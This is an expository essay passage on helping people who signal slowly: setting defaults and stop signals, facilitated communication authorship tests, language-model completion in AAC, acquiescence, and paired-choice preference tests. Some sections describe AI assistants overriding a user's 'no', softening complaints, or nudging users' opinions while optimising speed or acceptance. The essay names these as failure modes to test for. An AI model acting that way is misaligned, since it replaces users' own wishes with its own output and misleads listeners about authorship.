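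More options can also mean more work for someone who signals slowly. One yes/no answer gives the woman at most one bit of empowerment, however many things the caregiver offers, and she needs three answers to choose among eight. Suppose getting what she wants is worth 1, missing it is worth 0, and the effort of each answer subtracts 0.1. A menu of eight things that always includes her wish is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A menu of two that includes it 90 per cent of the time is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An assistant that preferred more options and ignored her effort would choose the menu of eight, though it is worth less to her.

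*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that increasing a user's empowerment can also reduce a bystander's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes measuring each person's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals and combining the results, again without estimating anyone's actual goal.

Du and colleagues recommend inferring the goal when an assistant can do so accurately, and suggest combining the two methods. A caregiver who can't work out what Lisa wants can still put the switch back under Lisa's thumb before leaving the room. Lisa doesn't have to answer any questions for this, and it lets her ask for anything later.

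### Defaults, small steps and a stop signal

Caregivers of disabled people often decide in advance what they will do when they can't be sure what the person wants. One method is a standing instruction. Suppose Lisa uses 20 answers to explain how she wants to lie at night, and this saves her one answer every night. After 20 nights, the instruction has saved as many answers as it took to give. But if her caregiver misunderstood, or her needs change, the caregiver will repeat the same mistake every night until someone asks again. Lisa therefore needs a regular review or an easy way to reopen the question.

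A default determines what happens if the person doesn't signal. A caregiver who thinks the woman wants a drink can wait for a signal before bringing it, or start bringing it and stop if she objects. Suppose she never moves involuntarily but misses one in five chances to signal, perhaps because she is drowsy.

| Chance she wants the drink | Default | She needs to signal | She misses out | She gets an unwanted drink |
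|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Wait for a signal | 90% of the time | 18% | 0% |
| 90% | Bring it unless she objects | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| 40% | Wait for a signal | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| 40% | Bring it unless she objects | 60% | 0% | 12% |

Bringing the drink saves her effort when she probably wants it, but the best default also depends on how serious each error is. If there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants something, waiting for a signal causes less expected harm only if an unwanted act is more than nine times as bad as going without. A caregiver should never treat silence as consent to an irreversible act, such as withdrawing a ventilator. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, since a paralysed person who stays in one position too long can develop pressure sores.

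Engineers build defaults into assistive machines too. In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), two people paralysed in all four limbs controlled a robot arm through brain implants. While assistance was on, the arm kept its grip on an object until the release signal passed a set threshold, so a weak or stray signal would not make it drop the object.

An assistant can also learn how cautious to be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let an agent depart from a conservative default only if the benefit outweighs a penalty. The penalty grows as the action moves further from the default in the view of several overseers, and the agent multiplies it by a caution level λ. After each action, λ changes by

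η × (loss − target),

where η is the step size and the loss is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5 per cent, one bad outcome raises λ as much as 19 acceptable ones lower it. The method keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes at or below the target, provided that enough caution eventually prevents them.

The method depends on observing those outcomes, though. If a person can report only half the mistakes and the assistant treats silence as success, the real error rate could be 10 per cent when the assistant records 5. The method also controls how often mistakes happen but not how bad they are, unless the designer assigns a larger loss to worse outcomes.

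Breaking an act into steps gives the person more chances to stop it. *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* describes a powered arm brace that divides taking a drink into reaching, grasping, drinking, moving the cup back and releasing it. A brain or eye signal starts each step, so one drink takes five signals. Seven able-bodied volunteers needed about two seconds on average to start a step.

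Extra chances to stop don't always help if the signal is unreliable. In the window example, suppose the woman can also stop the caregiver partway, and an unfinished attempt is worth −0.2 to her. If her stop signal is also 86.6 per cent reliable, it prevents most of the unwanted openings but interrupts some that she wanted. These effects cancel out, so the plan is worth 0.41 with or without the second chance. If an unwanted opening were worth −5 to her instead of −2, the second chance would raise the plan's value from 0.25 to 0.39. Dividing an action into steps is therefore most useful when a completed mistake is serious and an interruption does little harm.

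A stop signal works best if it never means anything else. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez et al., 2025) describes a paralysed participant who drove a car through a brain implant, moving a cursor to control speed and steering. For driving through a simulated town with traffic, the researchers added a separate click that brought the car to a full stop.

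Reserving a signal for one meaning leaves less capacity for other messages. Someone who can make two different movements or keep still has three possible signals, which carry up to 1.58 bits. If one movement always means stop, the other two signals carry at most one bit.

A person with only one movement would need a pattern, such as three twitches in a row, to stop something. In the blanket example, the woman's eyebrow goes up 90 per cent of the time when she means it to and 10 per cent of the time when she doesn't. If each twitch is independent, three in a row will happen by accident 0.1 per cent of the time, but she will fail to produce them 27 per cent of the time when she means to. With two twitches, the figures are 1 and 19 per cent.

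All these precautions can make a caregiver too cautious. Disability advocates speak of the *dignity of risk*, meaning that a disabled person is entitled to take ordinary risks and sometimes to regret them. A woman who has trouble swallowing may want to taste coffee even though she could choke. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 by her own values if she wants it and −2 if she doesn't. The caregiver should give it to her if the chance that she wants it is above 67 per cent. If that chance starts at 60 per cent, a single yes that is 86.6 per cent reliable raises it to 91 per cent, which is enough.

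But if the caregiver privately counts an unwanted coffee as −10, the threshold for acting rises just above the confidence that one yes can provide. The person being cared for then has to say yes twice to take a risk that someone who could pour their own coffee would take without asking anyone.

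## Checking that the message is the principal's own

A woman whose message asks for coffee despite the risk of choking is entitled to it only if the request is her own. If her assistant supplied the words, she bears a risk that the assistant chose. *Authorship* is whether the content of a message comes from the principal rather than the assistant. An assistant can be sincerely wrong about authorship, as the history of facilitated communication shows.

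### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person points to letters. Rosemary Crossley, a teacher, began using it in Australia in the 1970s. People who had never said a word seemed to type sentences and even long reports. According to *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, the helper was meant to steady the person's movements and withdraw support as they improved.

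Typed messages could have serious consequences. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* mentions a girl with cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability who asked through a helper to leave her institution and won a court's permission. It also mentions several cases in the United States in which typed messages contained allegations of sexual abuse.

To find out whether the typist or the helper is writing, researchers show the typist something the helper can't see. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) describes a 1993 experiment in which a screen let researchers show the typist and the helper different pictures. The pairs typed the right word only when both had seen the same picture.

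Saloviita and colleagues then tested every regular user of the method in two schools in a Finnish city. The 11 children had used it for one to three years. School staff considered six of them to be of normal or superior intelligence because of what they typed, although all 11 had been diagnosed with severe disability.

Supporters had complained that earlier tests were unnatural and stressful, so in Finland the school's own speech therapist ran the sessions, mostly in her usual room, and the helpers just closed their eyes when necessary. The researchers accepted rough spellings and words close in meaning.

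| What the child had to type | What the helper saw | Correct | Contained what only the helper had seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of an object | The same object | 63 of 72 | |
| The name of an object | Nothing | 1 of 49 | |
| The name of a picture | Other pictures | 0 of 34 | 13 |
| A description of a picture | One related word | 0 of 35 | 14 |
| A written word or phrase | The same words | 18 of 28 | |
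| A written word or phrase | Different words | 2 of 72 | 35 |

Altogether, the pairs got 81 of 100 answers right when the helper knew the answer and 3 of 190 when the helper didn't. In one task, the children saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit and the helpers saw only the word "sleeps". No pair mentioned a rabbit, but several typed that a girl was sleeping, and one added that she was in bed and it was night.

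Anxiety could explain why a child fails to name a picture, but not why the child's hand types the word shown on the helper's sheet. The children also had enough control to point. Eight of the ten who tried could point without help to all ten pictures on a page when the therapist named them, though only two could do the same with letters.

Those two could already write a little by themselves, and they wrote worse with help. One girl typed "teddy eats honey" on her own with only a space missing, but produced only nonsense with a helper. A boy who could write his name with a pen typed "gåujy" when his helper's eyes were closed. When the therapist secretly turned the keyboards face down, two children turned them back over. The other pairs went on typing on the blank surface.

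The method also drew attention away from signals the children could send themselves. A child who can pick out any of ten pictures can send up to 3.3 bits with each choice, yet none of the children used pictures to express themselves. Four of them also sometimes gave a fairly clear signal by resisting the typing by force or by spitting and kicking.

Eleven children in one city are a small sample, but their results match the rest of the evidence. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review for an international AAC society, considered only experiments that could show who was writing. It concluded that the helpers write the messages and that the method has no validity. *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, 2018) looked for later experiments on authorship and found none. RCSLT, the professional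 body for British speech and language therapists, says the method should not be used under any circumstances.

Some researchers have instead examined the style of the text for signs of who wrote it. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found traces of both the user and the helper, and argues that the two write together, but accepts that these traces don't show who supplied the content. *Does Linguistic Analysis Confirm the Validity of Facilitated Communication?* finds the reasoning in such studies circular, and attributes the odd style to the unusual way the text is produced. Even if the user does influence the style, a doctor who asks whether the user is in pain needs the answer itself to come from the user.

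### How helpers write without knowing it

Most helpers were probably not lying. *Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) argues that what helpers know affects which keys they press, even when they try not to let it, and that they then mistakenly credit the answers to the other person.

To study the first step, Wegner and colleagues gave 64 students yes/no questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and asked them to answer at random. The students got 82 per cent of the easy questions right, although random answers would have been right half the time. On hard questions, where they seldom knew the answer, they got 54 per cent.

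Another experiment added a partner. Nineteen students each placed one finger on a yes key and another on a no key, and the partner's fingers rested on top. The researchers told each student to sense from tiny muscle movements which key the partner wanted to press. But the partner was working with the researchers and never heard the questions, only the question numbers and a prompt to answer. The students still answered 87 per cent of the easy questions correctly. On average they gave the partner 36 per cent of the credit, and none gave the partner zero.

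A follow-up showed that belief in facilitated communication affects how much credit helpers give the partner much more than it affects whether they answer correctly. Students who had watched a film promoting it gave the partner 41 per cent of the credit, and those who had watched a film debunking it gave 24 per cent, but both groups were about equally likely to answer correctly. A sceptical helper may therefore influence the answers as much as a believer does.

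Students in these experiments only pressed yes or no, but the effect also occurs with typed text. In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, 40 students learned the method from a commercial training video and then helped a woman who they thought was disabled and unable to speak, but who was working with the researchers. All 40 produced text that they attributed at least partly to her, and most attributed all of it to her. For 89 per cent of them, the text matched information the researchers had given them, most of which she didn't know.

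A helper's confidence that a message came from the principal is very weak evidence that it did. When a signal is tested with questions whose answers are already known, the test is safer if whoever reads the signal doesn't know those answers.

### Spelling without touch

In newer methods, such as the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper usually holds up a letter board and prompts the person with words or gestures. The person's hand is free, so the helper can't push it towards a letter, but can still give cues. *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?*, on a website critical of these methods, cites a 1997 study that found visual cues in a helper's fingers, head and eyes. A helper who holds the board could also move it slightly.

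*Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, 2026) looked for studies whose design could show who was writing, and found none. The search covered 5,856 publications, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. A blind test of one mother and son was due to appear in a journal in 2018, but the mother withdrew her consent. The test's abstract is still online and reports no evidence of authentic communication. Schlosser and colleagues want people to stop using the methods until independent tests show that they work.

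Proponents object to both the review and the tests. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal told The Transmitter that the review's criteria were too narrow because they excluded studies of eye movements, body movements and writing style. Others say that blind tests are unethical and make people so anxious that they fail. Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026), in *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, call for more research but say that more such tests "are not what we have in mind".

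The best-known evidence on their side is a 2020 study by Jaswal. The Transmitter reports that people spelling with a letter board looked at most letters about half a second before pointing to them. People composing their own messages would do this, but people following a helper's cues might do it too.

A later study by Jaswal's group, *Jaswal et al. (2024)*, tested whether nonspeaking autistic people know how to spell. Letters lit up one at a time on a screen and the participants tapped them. Sixteen of the 31 participants were faster when the letters spelled a sentence they had just heard than when the order was meaningless. Jaswal says the study was not about authenticating any method of communication. But the result makes it more plausible that some of these people could write, which is a reason to look for a way they can write without help.

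In September 2026 the Autistic Self Advocacy Network published *Why Wouldn't You Try It?* under the name of Gregory Tino, an autistic man who uses Spelling to Communicate. The article says he was silent for 24 years, then became fluent with three different helpers after about a year of practice. It argues that refusing to believe in spelling is the greater danger. An outright ban would take away Tino's voice if the words are his, but if a helper is producing them, people who believe them may stop looking for what he really wants.

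A blind test could distinguish these possibilities for a particular pair without feeling like an examination. A friend could tell the person some news while the helper is out of the room, and the helper could come back and ask about it. Passing would be strong evidence that the person is the author. One failure would be weaker evidence against it, since the person might be tired or upset, so the friend should try again on other days and count every attempt.

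David Amaral, the journal editor who invited the commentary by Jaswal and colleagues, thinks a minority may benefit, particularly those who go on to type independently. He wants blind tests on enough people to find out who benefits. *ASHA 2025*, on the critics' website, quotes a group of proponents who say they are conducting rigorous trials of authorship and hope to present them in 2026.

### When a language model completes the message

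A language model can fill in a message much as a helper who knows the person well would. Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, put the average writing speed of people who use AAC at around five words a minute. At that speed, a twelve-word sentence takes almost two and a half minutes to write, while picking it from a list takes seconds.

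A person who chooses one of three suggestions supplies at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits, however long the suggestions are. If the person picks the top suggestion 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent, a choice supplies about 0.57 bits on average. Writing a twelve-word sentence letter by letter would take about 120 bits, at the two bits per letter that Dasher's language model needs. Nearly all the detail in the chosen sentence therefore comes from the model and whatever information it has about the conversation.

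The sentence may still be right, and the person might even have worded it the same way. Someone who always takes milk in their tea loses nothing if the model predicts it. But the message should depend on what the person wants to say, so that it would have been different if they had wanted to say something else. With three suggestions, all polite acceptances, it would not have been.

Other systems need more input. Gaines and Vertanen describe one in which people type only the first letter of each word and a model works out the rest from the conversation. Five letters supply at most 23.5 bits, much more than a choice from three options, but they can still be ambiguous. "I w t g h" could mean "I want to go home" or "I want to get help". A second system builds a sentence from a few keywords, and a third from a single word. If a man enters "doctor" and "tomorrow", the model has to decide whether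 he is asking for a visit, confirming one or trying to postpone it.

Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, expect people to accept longer predictions as they tire. The researchers suggest recording when people accept a prediction that is only close enough, and when they feel they have to edit it. A listener who hears the unedited sentence may take it for exactly what the person meant. Frisch and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, where a listener believes that the AI controls what the person says. Someone who wrote every word could then lose credit for the message.

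### What users say about speed and control

People who use AAC disagree about how much control to give up. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2026) cites an earlier study of conversations under time pressure, in which some users were willing to share authorship with a language model in return for speed, while others worried about authenticity and about how the AI might change their view of themselves. That earlier study was about humour, and a joke may no longer be funny if it comes two minutes late. It is reasonable to accept an approximate joke in order to join in, and an assistant that insisted on confirming each word would take that choice away.

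*I, Robot?* follows its lead author, Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC full-time for over a decade. He recorded everything he said through his device for seven months, trained a language model on it, and then used the model's suggestions every day for three months. The model was well-behaved but reflected only part of him, because he had avoided swearing and certain jokes, knowing he was being recorded, and had then removed other expressions that he didn't want the model to use by itself.

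The model imitated the mixture of cultures in his everyday speech, but it sometimes suggested intimate details from his life in the wrong company. His experience may not apply to someone like Lisa, because he types on a full keyboard and can easily read and reject a suggestion. Weinberg and colleagues note that for people who write slowly, rejecting or editing a suggestion often takes disproportionate effort.

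The sound of the words matters to users too. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people who use AAC. Most found their synthetic voice good enough for practical purposes, but a majority found it hard to personalize. Weinberg, who grew up in Argentina, spoke for more than ten years through voices that sounded nothing like him before he made one that did. Then the company behind it updated its software, and the voice began to change accent mid-sentence, though the words were still his own.

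### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Suggestions can also change what a person believes. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a language model that the researchers set up to favour one side. These participants' writing and their answers to a later survey both moved towards the model's side. *I, Robot?* cites several controlled experiments with this pattern. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* cites more recent work in which AI writing assistants systematically shifted the meaning of people's text towards conventional views.

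Participants in the 2023 experiment could type their own sentences whenever they disagreed. Someone who writes five words a minute has a much stronger reason to accept a sentence they only half agree with. It is unclear whether their opinions shift more as a result, because they are also used to other people guessing wrongly and may be better at ignoring wrong guesses.

When an AI's suggestions change a principal's opinions, authorship becomes harder to define as well as to check. If he accepts a suggested argument and comes to believe it, he will sincerely say afterwards that the message was his. A friend's argument can also change his mind, and we wouldn't say that the friend wrote his later opinions. Unlike most friends, though, the AI may also supply most of his sentences and choose which three replies he can give.

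### Testing an assistant

The blind test for human helpers also works on language models. A tester shows the person one of ten pictures, keeping it out of range of the assistant's camera and microphone, and asks the person to describe it. An assistant that was only guessing would name three pictures in a row correctly about once in a thousand tries. The tester must also hide the answer from anyone helping the person to respond.

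A designer can run a similar test on recorded conversations by replacing the person's clicks with random ones. If the system still produces sentences that suit the conversation, their suitability isn't evidence that the person is in control. (Shuffling the answers in the same way exposed the statistical flaw in the retracted brain-reading study.) The designer should also replace particular signals with their opposites. If "doctor, tomorrow, yes" and "doctor, tomorrow, no" both become "I look forward to seeing the doctor tomorrow", the model has overridden the person's "no".

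*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) proposes the reverse, keeping the decoded signal the same and varying the assistance. A researcher could compare the decoder alone, the decoder with a language model that completes the text, and the decoder with a model that holds back when uncertain. Suppose the decoder alone produces "cold". One model turns this into "I'm cold, please close the window" and another into "I'm cold, please bring a blanket". Since the signal was the same, the window and the blanket must have come from the models.

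Nagarajan would also increase the assistance gradually and measure how people's ratings of their own authorship change, along with how often they correct or override the system. The worry is an assistant that adapts to its user in ways that improve speed or acceptance while making something more important worse:

change in short-term performance > 0, while change in the user's lasting goals < 0.

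Nagarajan calls this neuroadaptive overfitting. The proposed remedy is for the system to help quickly when the person's intention is clear and little is at stake, offer alternatives when it is less certain, and ask for explicit confirmation when a mistake would be serious. A man would then get a lot of help when making a quick joke but very little when refusing an operation.

The proposal includes no experiments, and its measures have weaknesses. *Clever Hands* shows that people can misjudge who produced an answer, so a high authorship rating doesn't prove authorship. Replaying a recorded signal becomes less realistic after the first sentence, because a real user would have reacted to what the system wrote.

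A third test is whether the person can still say something unlikely. A system with a confident prior can do well on everyday phrases but make rare ones almost impossible to write. Frisch and colleagues suggest asking people to copy phrases with unusual words, or to compose text they expect the system to handle badly. Names, acronyms and passwords are obvious examples. The tester should also include unwelcome messages, such as a complaint about the caregiver or a refusal of treatment, since a model that has learned polite phrasing may soften them.

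Wegner's experiments suggest a simple test. The tester privately asks the person to give a wrong answer to an easy question, for example that a triangle has four sides. Helpers find it hard not to give the right answer, and a language model may also correct the mistake. If the final answer is still "four", the person has overruled the assistant.

### Why a bare yes is weak evidence

The easiest check is to show the person the finished message and ask whether it is what they meant. Suppose a model's sentences are right 70 per cent of the time, and the person says yes to 95 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. They might approve a wrong sentence because they are tired, it is close enough, or correcting it would take ten minutes.

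- The sentence is right and they say yes: 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.67
- The sentence is wrong and they say yes: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- Probability that it is right after a yes: 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.18) ≈ 0.79

The yes raised the probability only from 70 to 79 per cent. If the person accepted 10 per cent of wrong sentences, it would have risen to 96 per cent. An assistant can get closer to 96 per cent by making no as easy to give as yes and not making the person start again after a no.

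The assistant can also ask a question that someone is unlikely to answer correctly out of habit. It can show its sentence among three plausible alternatives in random order, with a fifth option for "none of these". A person who always presses the first button would then choose the assistant's sentence at most a quarter of the time, instead of saying yes every time. Reading five options takes more effort than answering yes or no, so the assistant should save this check for messages that matter.

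The confirmation must also reach the listener without being influenced by the helper or model that helped produce the message. The Finnish children's keyboards had "yes" and "no" keys, but the helper who guided a child's hand to the letters could also guide it to those keys. If a language model has expanded Lisa's message, someone who hasn't seen the expanded version could watch her eyebrow for the answer while a recorded voice reads out the options.

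Frisch and colleagues suggest letting people review their logs later and rate how accurate each message was and how much control they had over it. This gives them time to notice what they let through in a hurry. But if the AI's suggestions have changed their minds, they may now agree with a message they would originally have rejected.

For a serious decision, the assistant should therefore get the person's answer before it suggests any words. A doctor could ask a locked-in man whether he wants to stay on a ventilator, and repeat the question until his unaided answers are clear. If he says yes, a language model could then help him explain why. If it suggests "I want to see my grandchildren grow up" and he accepts, the doctor has much weaker evidence that the grandchildren are his reason than that he wants the ventilator.

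## When the principal's goals are still forming

A locked-in man can have an answer before anyone speaks, so a doctor can ask him for it before anyone suggests words. A two-year-old whose father offers her a mango for the first time may have no opinion about mangoes yet, and a young man with a profound intellectual disability may have none about a day centre he has never visited. Both, like Lisa, can send only a few bits, but an assistant could read every bit correctly and still not find a settled wish. Assistance games fix the goal before play begins, whereas these principals' goals may form during the exchange, and the assistant's offers may influence them.

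### Messages that fail at first

An infant in a highchair has good reason to signal, because it can get very little without help. In *'I beg your pardon?'*, Golinkoff (1986) followed infants who could not yet talk as they had lunch with their mothers. Sometimes the mother understood at once, and sometimes she missed the signal altogether. In other episodes, which Golinkoff calls negotiations, the mother failed to understand at first, and the infant repeated or changed the signal until the episode ended in success or failure. First attempts often failed, and the infants were more persistent and inventive than earlier research had suggested.

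An assistant that measured its own success would leave out the signals it missed. Suppose an infant signals 100 times, and the assistant understands 40 signals at once, works out another 40 and never notices the other 20. It would record 80 signals and 80 successes. Somebody else has to watch the infant to find the missing 20.

It can also be hard to tell whether a negotiation uncovered a wish or created one. A mother holds up a spoon, then a cup, then a banana, and her son grabs the banana. He may have just wanted something to do and taken the first thing that looked interesting, though she will conclude that he wanted the banana all along. She could check by varying the order over several lunches. If he had the banana in mind, he should refuse everything else whenever it comes. If the wish forms as he looks, what he accepts will depend on the order.

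By eighteen months, children seem to care about more than getting the object they ask for. In *Infants Communicate in Order to Be Understood*, Grosse, Behne and colleagues (2010) studied how children aged 18, 24 and 30 months repair failed requests. In one condition, an adult misunderstood the request but handed over the right object anyway. The children still tried to clarify what they had meant.

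This would confuse an assistant that assumes it has succeeded once it delivers an object. Suppose it brings a ball and is 90 per cent sure that the child wanted one. It assumes that the child will signal again 80 per cent of the time if the object is wrong, and only 10 per cent of the time if it is right. The child signals again.

- The ball was right and the child signals again: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
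- The ball was wrong and the child signals again: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- Probability that the ball was right: 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.08) ≈ 0.53

After one more signal, the probability falls to about 12 per cent, and the assistant takes away the ball the child wanted. Its list of goals contained only objects. If it had also included being understood, the assistant could have said "ball" and watched whether the child stopped.

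Psychologists disagree about how much infants understand of what a listener has in mind. A child might correct an adult just because a misunderstanding usually ends with the wrong toy. Donnellan's doctoral thesis is a reason not to assume a deeper understanding. Caregivers reported that toddlers start pretending not to hear requests at about 18 months, which would require some grasp of how requests work, but Donnellan could not demonstrate this in an experiment. Toddlers also reacted no differently when one person ignored another's request than when that person had not noticed it. The remedy for the assistant with the ball is the same whether or not infants understand what the listener has in mind.

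### Questions that a child will say yes to

As children begin to talk, adults start asking them yes/no questions. Fritzley (2000), in *Do Young Children Always Say Yes to Yes-No Questions?*, tested whether the answers are informative. The study included 20 children at each age from two to five. Each child saw four familiar objects, such as a toothbrush and a ball, and four unfamiliar ones, such as a tyre pressure gauge, whose names and uses the experimenter first explained. The experimenter asked four questions about each object. The right answer was yes to one and no to another, and the other two used made-up words and had no right answer. The table shows how often the children said yes when they should not have.

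| Age | Right answer was no, familiar object | Right answer was no, unfamiliar object | Made-up word, unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 87% |
| 3 | 9% | 38% | 46% |
| 4 | 8% | 18% | 31% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 9% |

The experimenter had told the children that they could say "I don't know". None of the two- and three-year-olds did, even when the question was nonsense.

For unfamiliar objects, the two-year-olds said yes about 94 per cent of the time when yes was the right answer and 71 per cent of the time when it was wrong. After a yes, an assistant that started from even odds could therefore be only 57 per cent confident that yes was right. A no would be much better evidence, with an 82 per cent chance of being right, because the children rarely said no by mistake. On average, an answer supplied about 0.07 bits, less than the 0.12 bits from a yes-or-no signal that is right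 70 per cent of the time.

Fritzley and Lee's *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (2003) reports the same general pattern across four experiments. Two-year-olds consistently favoured yes, three-year-olds gave mixed results, and four- and five-year-olds showed no bias when they understood the question. When they didn't understand it, they tended to say no, so an assistant that uses a word they don't know may record a refusal of something they would have liked.

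Other experiments that Fritzley reviews had mixed results. In one from 1975, 62 per cent of three-year-olds said yes to "El camino real?" when the adult's voice rose at the end. In another, from 1999, children aged three to seven who answered questions about a short film showed no clear bias. Children in interviews about sexual abuse sometimes wrongly said no when asked whether anyone had touched them. They may have been embarrassed, or may have learned that saying no ends the questioning.

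All of Fritzley's questions were about facts, such as whether the ball was round. A two-year-old may answer more accurately when asked whether she wants her lunch, and many parents would say that theirs has no trouble refusing it. But nobody can check those answers independently. The known-answer tests that work for Lisa's eyebrow would show that a toddler's yes is unreliable on questions about facts, but not how far to trust the toddler's yes when asked about wanting the mango.

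Offering two spoken options doesn't solve the problem. Science News' *Toddlers tend to opt for the last thing in a set* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds overwhelmingly answered "this or that" questions with the last option. They may have been echoing it. A parent can catch this by asking again with the order reversed, since a child who only echoes will change her answer. Slightly older preschoolers seem to do better. In one comparison, they were biased towards yes on yes-or-no questions but showed no bias between two named options.

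### Acquiescence and the way people ask

People with intellectual disabilities tend to agree with an interviewer whatever the question, a pattern called acquiescence. Sigelman and colleagues drew attention to it in 1981 and summarised it roughly as "when in doubt, say yes". According to *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*, people with intellectual disabilities may also favour the most recent option, and harder questions are more likely to get biased answers. One check is to ask opposite questions some time apart. If a woman says yes to both "Are you happy here?" and "Are you unhappy here?", her assistant can learn little from either answer.

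Some researchers think the questioner causes much of this. In *Questioning the answer* (2010), Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues retell an exchange that the psychologist Mark Rapley analysed. An interviewer needed one of three standard answers from a woman called Anne: never, sometimes or usually. She said no, which was a good answer but not one of the three. The interviewer asked "never?", then offered "sometimes", and Anne did not change her answer. She switched to one that fitted the form only after the interviewer added "or usually". Rapley doubts that this was submissiveness. She may have realised that the interviewer could not accept a no.

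His argument is a problem for an assistant that repeats questions to reduce errors. Repetition helps with a twitching eyebrow because the twitch has nothing to do with the question. But Anne could hear that the interviewer was dissatisfied, so the second question also hinted that she should change her answer. An assistant that repeats a question only after a no will push people towards yes. It should decide in advance to ask every question twice, whatever the first answer is, and tell the person so.

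Pilnick and colleagues also recorded eight meetings in England at which young people with moderate to profound intellectual disabilities, their families and professionals planned what would happen after school. Government policy was that the young person should be in control, and the professionals tried to follow it. At one meeting they invited a young man called Stephen to add anything he liked to the agenda. He hesitated and said he couldn't think of anything. Neither could his father, who hadn't been sure what would happen at the meeting. When the father later raised transport, he learned it was outside the meeting's scope.

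Stephen could speak in short sentences, so a shortage of bits doesn't explain his silence. He may have had no wishes about an agenda he had only just heard of. Visiting a few day services beforehand would have given him something to have wishes about. Pilnick and colleagues conclude that attempts to allow self-determination can undermine it. Two of the other young people had almost no speech and limited understanding, so an open invitation would have helped them even less.

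### Offering real things in pairs

Behavioural psychologists avoid most of these problems by putting two real things in front of a person and recording which one they take. In an earlier method, from 1985, staff presented one item at a time and counted it as highly preferred if the person approached it on more than 80 per cent of trials. But someone who reaches for everything makes every item look like a favourite, much as a two-year-old agrees with every question. In 1992, Fisher and colleagues had staff present the items in pairs instead, so that the person has to leave one behind.

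Twelve items make 66 pairs. If a person had a fixed order of preference and never made a mistake, staff could find it with far fewer choices, but the extra ones help show whether there is an order to find. A man might take juice over milk, milk over water, and water over juice, and no ranking fits all three choices. Random choices would produce a circle like this in a quarter of all sets of three items. Twelve items contain 220 such sets, so random choices would produce 55 circles on average, while a settled ranking would produce none.

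A man may have preferences and still choose in circles, for example because he is less thirsty by the twentieth pair or always reaches to his right. Staff should vary which side each item is on, count how often he takes from each side, and spread the pairs over several days.

A quicker method is to lay out all the items and remove each one after the person takes it, which ranks twelve items in eleven choices. If staff put the chosen item back, the person may keep taking the same favourite, and staff won't learn what else they like. But the person has to be able to look along the whole row and reach any part of it, so someone who can only look left or right needs to be offered two items at a time.

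Paired choice also works for options that aren't physical objects. *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment* (2026) used it to compare kinds of social contact. One participant, Marley, chose head rubs 92 per cent of the times they were offered and eye contact only 22 per cent. Another, Alex, chose a game called "copy me" 93 per cent of the time and comments about the day's schedule 32 per cent. Neither ever chose the control option. An assistant that assumed everyone enjoys eye contact would have misjudged Marley.

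Psychologists test whether a choice means anything by checking whether the chosen item is a *reinforcer*, something that makes a person more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Green and colleagues (1991) did this with people who had profound and multiple disabilities. Items that the participants often approached in a systematic test usually worked as reinforcers, and the others did not. Staff opinions about what each person liked differed from the test results, as they had in Green and colleagues' 1988 study. Someone who relied on staff opinions alone would sometimes have offered people things they made no effort to get.

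Staff opinion was still useful for deciding what to test. Green and colleagues found that their standard set of twelve items was broadly adequate, but that caregivers could sometimes improve it. A caregiver may be the only one who knows that a man likes the sound of a vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner can then be added to the test, and his own choices decide where it ranks. The preferences also tended to last, which is some evidence that the test measured settled likings rather than passing moods.

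The method is least helpful for people who move very little. Spevak (2008) notes that researchers have accepted looking, turning towards an item, smiling and laughing in place of reaching, but that few of their studies have involved people with minimal movement. Behaviorist Book Club's *Assessment & Research* summarises an experiment that included people whom staff had persistently struggled to teach. No item worked as a reinforcer for any of them, and they differed from the other participants in how much they moved and how long they took to respond.

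These people may have preferences that the test missed. If a woman needs 20 seconds to turn her head and the tester takes the item away after ten, she will appear indifferent to everything. Reinforcement also requires her to notice that her movement brought the music, which is harder if the movement is slow or slight. Given this result, though, her carers cannot yet rely on the test and have only their own opinions, which Green and colleagues give them reason to doubt.

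### Whose judgement the assistant should follow

Even a clear signal may not settle what the assistant should do. For example, a two-year-old pushes her coat away on a freezing day. An assistant that follows her present wishes will leave the coat off. One that follows the wishes it expects her to endorse later will put it on if it thinks she will be glad of it in ten minutes. One that follows her father's judgement of her interests will put it on because he tells it to.

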